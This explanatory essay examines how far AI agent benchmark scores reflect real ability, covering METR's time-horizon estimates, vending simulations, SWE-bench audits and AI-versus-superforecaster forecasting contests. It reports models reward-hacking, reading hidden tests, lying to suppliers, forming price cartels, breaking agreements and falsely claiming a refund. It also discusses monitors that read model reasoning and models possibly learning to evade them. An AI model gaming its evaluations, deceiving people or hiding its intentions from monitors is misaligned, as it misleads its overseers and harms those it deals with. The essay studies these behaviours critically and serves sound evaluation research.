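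The designer has to multiply the weekly success rates for each canteen before averaging across canteens. Suppose the weekly rate is 99% in half of the canteens and 80% in the other half. The correct prediction for success over ten weeks is (0.99¹⁰ + 0.80¹⁰) / 2 = 51%, but raising the overall average of 89.5% to the tenth power gives only 33%. A designer who used the lower figure would wrongly attribute the 18-point difference to the agent's ability to recover, even if it had none.

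Parts of this experiment exist. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate at looking up numbers or adding numbers than at doing both in a chain. HORIZON joins separate tasks that a tester can also run alone. Zhao suggests giving agents progressively longer sections of the same task, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors.

Doing this with realistic tasks would be expensive. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a predicted 60% takes about 96 runs. Andon Labs pays $810 for one simulated year of running a vending machine, so 96 of those runs would cost nearly $78,000 for a single model.

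## Do high scores come from doing the task?

METR checks an agent's runs for cheating before it fits a time horizon, because a pass doesn't prove that the agent did the work. A high bank balance or a faster training script doesn't prove it either. The agent may have exploited a fault in the scoring, or its scaffold may have done the difficult part. A low score can also mislead if the test rejects correct answers.

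### Why better search finds more faults

Suppose the canteen simulator mistakenly refunds every cancelled order twice. An agent that tries one sensible plan will probably never notice, but one that tries hundreds and keeps the plan with the highest balance may end up with one that makes money from cancellations and feeds nobody. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat, because it only has to choose the plan with the highest balance.

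If each new plan has an independent 0.2% chance of triggering the fault, the chance that at least one of *n* plans does so is

1 − 0.998ⁿ

This is 2% for 10 plans, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. Honest improvements also become harder to find as the agent approaches the best possible plan, but exploiting the fault still raises the score by as much as before. Pass/fail tasks are less vulnerable because an agent that can pass honestly gains nothing by exploiting a fault.

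METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had reward-hacked in 39 of its 128 runs on RE-Bench, or 30%. On HCAST, METR's larger suite of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR thought the likely reason was that agents can see how RE-Bench computes the score, which they usually can't on HCAST. RE-Bench's open-ended scores may also have contributed. The rate varied widely between RE-Bench tasks and was close to 100% on one that involved speeding up a training script.

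Asking an agent not to reward-hack is easy but unreliable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, includes a test of different prompts. The model reward-hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request evidently didn't stop the reward hacking.

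### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

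| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

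The differences come from how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the five cheating runs are excluded. The 30% rate is right only if the agent could not have solved any of the five honestly, and the 80% rate only if it could have solved them all. Excluding them assumes that they were no harder for the agent than the other tasks, which is doubtful because an agent may cheat mainly when it is stuck.

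METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. All of them depend on which runs it identified as cheating. Dropping those runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is far outside the range the task suite can measure reliably. The true figure could even be below 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

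METR therefore judged the model mainly on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks, with little weight on the time horizon. This evidence led METR to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded, reasonably, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

### Profit from lies and price-fixing

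A vending agent that lies to a wholesaler is less clearly cheating. Only the final balance counts, so lies that lower costs raise the score. Giving a false quote also differs from exploiting a bug in the simulator, because bargaining is part of the job and the agent still has to stock the machine and set prices.

Lying to suppliers is common among the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest balance, so an agent can reach the top of the leaderboard honestly.

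Lying could still earn the other agents money. In the earlier example of a drink that costs the agent $1, the best possible profit is $10.21 a day. If a false quote lowers the cost to $0.90, that profit rises about 9%, to $11.10. To measure the effect of lying in the real benchmark, Andon Labs could rerun an agent with suppliers that ignore claims about other offers.

Price-fixing requires competitors, so it happens only in the Arena. Press reports have confused the Arena with the solo test, in which the model has no rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links Opus 5's solo balance of $11,182 to broken agreements with rivals. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* likewise includes attempted price coordination among the ways Opus 4.6 reached its solo balance of $8,018. It also mentions lies to suppliers and a false claim to have refunded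 a customer, either of which could have raised that balance.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Inc. Russia reports that it broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and always decided against it, though it played only four games and had different opponents.

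### Whether a benchmark should punish deception

One argument for counting these profits is that the agents were following the stated goal in a simulation. People lie in board games such as Diplomacy without being dishonest elsewhere. Excluding dishonest profits would also understate how well an AI system can acquire money, which the benchmark is partly meant to measure.

Petersson argues that the behaviour matters even though the setting is artificial, because people can usually tell a game from real life and nobody has shown that current models can. However, the agents did know they were in a simulation, and the researchers describe their findings as closer to individual observations than to a firm comparison of how trustworthy the models are.

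The balance alone is misleading for someone who wants to hire an agent. A real business that fixes prices or withholds refunds can face fines and lose customers, but the simulator includes few of these losses. If a designer deducted a penalty for each lie, the ranking would depend on the size of the penalty. An agent that earns $11,000 and lies 20 times would keep $10,000 with a $50 penalty per lie, but only $1,000 with a $500 penalty.

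Reporting misconduct separately seems better, because readers can see both how much the agent earned and how it behaved. Andon Labs already does this informally, with balances on its leaderboard and examples of misconduct in blog posts. A systematic count of misconduct would be more useful but takes careful reading. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule avoids treating bad memory as dishonesty, but it probably misses some lies.

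### Tests that reject correct work

An agent can also fail because the task is broken. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a description of a software bug and runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of those audited (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

Of the audited problems, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and rejected working solutions. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for features missing from the description. For example, one original code change fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

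The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and faulty problems are more common among those. OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems among the 138 it audited, which is 16.4% of all 500 problems. It did not check the other 362 in this audit.

If an honest agent could solve none of the 82 flawed problems, its score could not exceed 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% by then, so the test, rather than the models, may have caused the slow recent progress. The flaws also favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included it from memory of later versions of the software. A more capable model without that memory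 might have failed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, according to NeuronFeed, a technology news site. The replacement isn't necessarily worse, since 16.4% is only a minimum for the older benchmark's share of broken tasks. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' failures, but its published examples are easy to check and quite convincing. CORE-Bench also had tasks that rejected valid answers.

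### How much the scaffold contributes

On ARC-AGI-3, which tests agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a scaffold that included OpenAI's context-management features. It got both scores on the same day in September 2026, so the 37-point gap can't be due to progress in the model.

Using a better scaffold is legitimate if the rules allow it, and a customer who will use OpenAI's features may care more about the 99.9% score. The foundation uses the standard scaffold to compare models, because otherwise a developer's engineering could be mistaken for a better model. Testing a competitor's model with equivalent features would help determine whether they help only OpenAI's models, which can't be determined from the two scores. If the competitor's score rose just as much, most of the gain would come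 from the scaffold.

A common scaffold isn't neutral either, since CORE-Bench's own scaffold suited Claude Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.4. Publishing both scores, as the foundation does, is therefore more informative than choosing one, though it roughly doubles the number of runs. That is affordable for short tasks but expensive for a simulated year, at several hundred dollars a run.

### What it costs to trust a score

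Designers can guard against reward hacking by hiding the scorer. They can show the agent a practice score and compute the final score out of its reach, on different data. A large gap between the two scores is a warning sign. But giving the agent no feedback makes the task less realistic, because engineers can normally time their own scripts. Hiding the tests also doesn't always prevent reward hacking, as GPT-5.6 Sol's runs show, and it makes unfair requirements harder to notice.

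Testers can also read the runs, but a run may contain thousands of messages, so they usually need a program to pick out suspicious ones. Such programs work better when they can see the model's written reasoning. METR (2025) tested this by giving models clues to the answers. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model was using one.

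People still have to check what the monitor flags. METR's suite has 228 tasks with six runs each, or 1,368 runs. Suppose the agent cheats in 5% of them, and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 5% of the honest runs. The monitor will flag about 127 runs, roughly half of them false alarms, and miss about seven cases of cheating. Even a few missed cases could change the time horizon considerably if they are among the suite's five tasks longer than 16 hours, which have only 30 runs between them.

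A low rate of detected cheating can also be a bad sign. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, partly because OpenAI doesn't train its models against their written reasoning, and such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learnt to avoid detection. Testers could plant known cases of cheating and check that the monitor finds them, but this wouldn't cover methods they haven't thought of.

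Reporting several figures, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, takes almost no extra work once the runs have been checked, but a developer can then quote whichever figure suits it. METR's standard rule limits this problem because METR chose it before seeing the results.

Independent audits are harder to arrange. For the original SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select the benchmark's 500, and many faulty ones still got through. The later audit had at least six engineers review each problem and another team confirm any fault. Auditors of unreleased models also depend on the developer for access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of their review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based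 on non-public information and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

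## What do the scores say about human experts and real work?

An agent can earn a high score without cheating and still perform well below an expert's level. Before claiming that an agent matches experts, a tester needs to know who the experts were and whether they had the same questions, time and help as the agent. The most public dispute about such a claim is in forecasting.

Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the claim rests on a frozen human baseline and unsuitable questions.

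### What "indistinguishable" means

The Institute tested whether each system could be exactly as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast.

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the Institute can't conclude that any of these systems is worse than the superforecasters.

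The test also doesn't show that they are equal, because a test with too little data often misses a real difference. If the superforecasters' true advantage were exactly one standard error, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it only 26% of the time. If the advantage were twice as large, the test would still detect it only 64% of the time.

The Institute says that parity between AI and superforecasters is "likely", that many of the confidence intervals overlap, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. On market questions alone, Cassi ranks above the superforecasters, the first time a named system has done so. On dataset questions, 17 submissions rank above them on a preliminary leaderboard. The Institute thinks market questions are the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

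With so many entrants, some will rank high by luck. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose 20 systems are each one standard error worse than the superforecasters. Each would still have a 16% chance of ranking above them, and if those chances were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. The real chance is lower because the systems share many questions and the same human baseline. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but Good Judgment reports that three had fallen below them by April.

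Luck is a less convincing explanation when 17 submissions are ahead at once. Progress was also faster than most people expected. In a survey the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

### People who last forecast in 2024

The superforecasters' score still dates from July 2024, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the Institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time.

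Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It cites a randomised trial from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. This is a good reason to doubt that the 2024 score shows how well a team of superforecasters would do for a client. But the score is already a group median, which cancels out many individual mistakes. A reader of the earlier ForecastBench update by Bastani and colleagues complained of the opposite bias, because a single model had to compete against a crowd. Cassi partly avoids that disadvantage by combining forecasts from several models.

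Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of the Institute's examples of market questions are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest on record. Sports and climate databases can settle both, so they are much like dataset questions. These examples weaken the claim that market questions mainly test judgement about unusual events, though two examples don't show how common such questions are.

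The company also suspects that the best systems rely on market prices, as many earlier entrants to ForecastBench evidently did. It cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and its written reasoning relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one question is weak evidence. A forecast of 92% would have scored almost as well, with a Brier score of 0.0064 compared with a perfect 0, and somebody who often says 100% will eventually be badly wrong.

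Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket over 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. About two-fifths of the lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Sixteen races on one day are a small sample with closely related outcomes, and no AI system took part.

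The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions. The new round would replace the weakest part of the comparison, but Good Judgment expects it to repeat the original mistake if the superforecasters again work alone.

### Fresh professionals on the same questions

Metaculus's FutureEval already has a fresh human baseline because professionals answer some of the same questions as its bots. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for each season with a human comparison. A negative number means the professionals did better.

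| Season | Bots' score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. With that p-value, the average is about 0.08 standard errors below zero, so one standard error is roughly 3.2 points. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), but the improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is far too large to be.

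Showing that two teams are equal for practical purposes requires deciding beforehand how small a difference wouldn't matter, then checking that the whole interval lies within that limit. On this scale, a score of −5 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of about 67% when the professionals gave it 70%. With a limit of 5 points either way, the spring result would pass narrowly and the summer result would fail. Both would fail with a limit of 3 points. If questions vary as much as they did in spring, narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 1,270 questions, compared with the 99 asked that season.

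The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, according to Metaculus. If each question were a fair coin toss, a split that uneven would be unlikely (p ≈ 0.005). But a team can win more questions without being more accurate overall. For example, if the professionals always say 95% and the bots always say 90%, the bots lose 5 points each time the event happens and gain 69 each time it doesn't. If the true chance is 93%, the professionals win 93% of the questions, but the teams' total scores are almost equal. Something similar may have happened in spring, since many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

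Individual rankings are more favourable to people. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. The best spring bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so a single bot would probably give worse forecasts than the team results suggest. But more bots don't always help, since all 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer.

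These rankings are also noisy, and they add up points, so a bot ranks lower if it misses questions. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the professionals but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The team comparison is better evidence of accuracy on answered questions, because the individual ranking also measures how reliably a bot submits forecasts.

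In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. The last two seasons fit that projection reasonably well. They also address part of Good Judgment's criticism, because the professionals' forecasts were recent, and the professionals could work together and faced the same questions. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but that finding no longer matches the results.

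### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

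This could mean that a good forecasting agent is cheap to build, or that luck strongly affects the rankings. A Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and people took the top two places in spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a human forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best.

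The Cup also rewards entrants for staying close to the right answer for as long as possible, which suits a program that can check the news at any hour. Frequent updating is useful to anyone who needs current forecasts, but it isn't the same as better judgement. De Neufville describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans, which few people would do for one question.

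Some developers have also made money from their forecasts. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, started at $100,000 in June and had grown by 6% when Hindustan Times reported on the Cup. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That is one of the best returns in Kalshi's history, and someone singled out for such a return was probably lucky as well as skilled.

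The Cup lasts four months, so it can't show how well AI systems forecast years ahead. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Current contests may therefore miss part of the most valuable human skill. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a test of this, with roughly 35 year-long questions for people and AI agents. The last questions will resolve at the end of 2027.

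Matching people is also of little use on subjects that people forecast badly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives AI itself as the clearest example. Both the best people and the best AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. Some experts think these repeated underestimates may be one large correlated error, since many advances in AI happen together, rather than proof that the method fails. The problem would barely affect scores in a contest that covers many unrelated subjects.

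Price might matter more to buyers than small differences in accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. De Neufville argues that the harder problem is making forecasts useful. Decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances, which a Brier score doesn't measure.

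### A vending simulator and a real shop

The vending business allows a more direct comparison between a benchmark and a job. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

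The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

The early Vending-Bench simulator could not have revealed all of these weaknesses, because its buyers never argued for a discount. It did show that an agent could handle the simple steps of running a business and still make strange mistakes over time. Project Vend suggests that the same is true in a real shop, but that income in the simulator does not predict income there.

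Anthropic later reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the shop from losing money. Vending-Bench scores were rising too, so the simulated and real results at least moved in the same direction. But Anthropic was reporting on its own product. It had also changed the model and the tools together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the shopkeeper, which probably made its job harder than usual. No person ran the same shop under the same conditions, so its losses can't be compared with a human manager's.

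### Faster tasks and faster research

For machine-learning research, the closest thing to a real-world test is developers' own records. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. The finding is self-reported but striking, because the company's models had already beaten the best human results on its main suite of research tasks.

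The two findings don't conflict. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, that 30 of those days go on tasks which agents can do ten times as fast, and that the other 70 go on work which they can't speed up. The project now takes 70 + 3 = 73 days, so research moves

100 / 73 = 1.37 times as fast

Consider a 100-day project in which agents can do 30 days of the work. Even if they finished their share instantly, the project would still take 70 days, a speed-up of only 1.43 times. To double the pace, agents would have to cut the total time by half. Benchmarks usually measure the speed-up on the 30 days, not the other 70, which might include waiting for experiments or deciding what to study.

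OpenAI tracks how often its agents succeed at real research tasks inside the company. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, looked at OpenAI's chart in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) and read the results as flat. This is a second-hand reading of a company's own measurements, and a flat line has more than one explanation. Staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, as in this invented example:

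| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80 tasks, 60% solved | 20 tasks, 10% solved | 50% |
| Autumn | 40 tasks, 80% solved | 60 tasks, 30% solved | 50% |

The agent got much better at both kinds of task, but the overall rate didn't change. OpenAI could check for this by running its older and newer agents on the same tasks. Without that comparison, Naam's reading is a reason to doubt that benchmark gains carry over fully to real work, but not strong evidence that progress there has stopped.

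Company records have an advantage over benchmarks because they cover tasks that somebody needed done. But the developer chooses the tasks, defines success and decides which charts to publish, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change in a chart reflects a change in the agents.

### The terms of a fair contest

The three forecasting contests differ in ways that affect what their results mean.

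| | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Superforecasters in July 2024 | Ten professionals per season | Anyone who enters |
| Same questions for people and current AI systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Teamwork | Median of people working largely alone | Professionals could confer, and both sides had a team median | Entrants ranked individually |

Comparing human and AI forecasts on the same questions and dates removes the need to adjust for difficulty. Averaging improves both human and AI forecasts, so teams should be compared with teams and individuals with individuals.

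Equal time is harder to define, because a bot can read far more than a person in the same period. In FutureEval, professionals had three days per question and bots had 90 minutes, but giving both sides 90 minutes would mostly test reading speed. A contest could instead report accuracy at several time limits and prices, as RE-Bench did for research engineering, so that buyers could use the results that match their deadlines.

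The rules on tools also matter, because skilled human forecasters already use AI for research. If the contest allows AI, the human score partly measures AI, but if it doesn't, forecasters have to work without a tool they would use in their job. Testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI would address both problems. Good Judgment says it always keeps people involved in its client work, so the results for people with AI would be especially relevant to its claims.

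Human forecasters and bot developers should also have similar incentives. In the 2026 Summer Cup, the human participants shared $5,000, while outside developers in Metaculus's spring bot tournament competed for $50,000. A startup can also use a high rank to attract customers. Large prizes for the top few places create another problem, because an entrant who is behind may gain by making extreme forecasts. Paying everyone according to a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts avoids this.

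Good Judgment proposes a contest between people and AI systems, with questions from real decision-makers, several time horizons, regular updates and a public dashboard. Most of these features would address the gaps in current tests. The dashboard would need a delay so that people and AI systems couldn't copy each other's forecasts. The sponsor should also decide how small a difference in scores counts as a tie before anyone makes a forecast.

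### How to test whether scores carry over

Even a fair contest would compare people and agents only on the test. To find out whether scores predict performance at work, researchers need to compare several agents and see whether those with higher scores also do the job better.

In the canteen case, researchers could pick five agents with very different simulator scores and have each handle the ordering for a randomly assigned group of real schools for a term. A sixth group would keep its usual managers. The researchers would decide in advance how to measure success, for example by the cost per meal, the food thrown away and the number of pupils who went without lunch. They would also count the hours staff spent correcting the agents, since an agent that needs constant supervision may save nothing.

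If simulator scores had no connection with real performance, the five agents would finish in the same order in the simulator and in real work by chance once in 120 times (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120). With three agents, this would happen once in six times, which is too often for a matching order to be convincing.

The trial would need about 63 canteens per group, or 378 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups that is half as large as the typical difference between individual canteens. Switching each canteen between its manager and an agent every month would require fewer canteens, because each could be compared with itself. But a manager who took over a storeroom full of unsold yoghurt would start the month at a disadvantage, so researchers would have to reset the stock or exclude the first week.

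Research is easier to divide into separate tasks. The CORE-Bench trial randomly assigned papers to be reproduced with or without an agent. A larger version could use a laboratory's everyday tasks, with graders who don't know which results came from an agent. To compare agents with people on open-ended questions, the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues would need to give human researchers the same six days. OpenAI already records its agents' success on real tasks, so it could start by giving a random share of those tasks to staff working without agents and comparing the time taken and the quality of the results.
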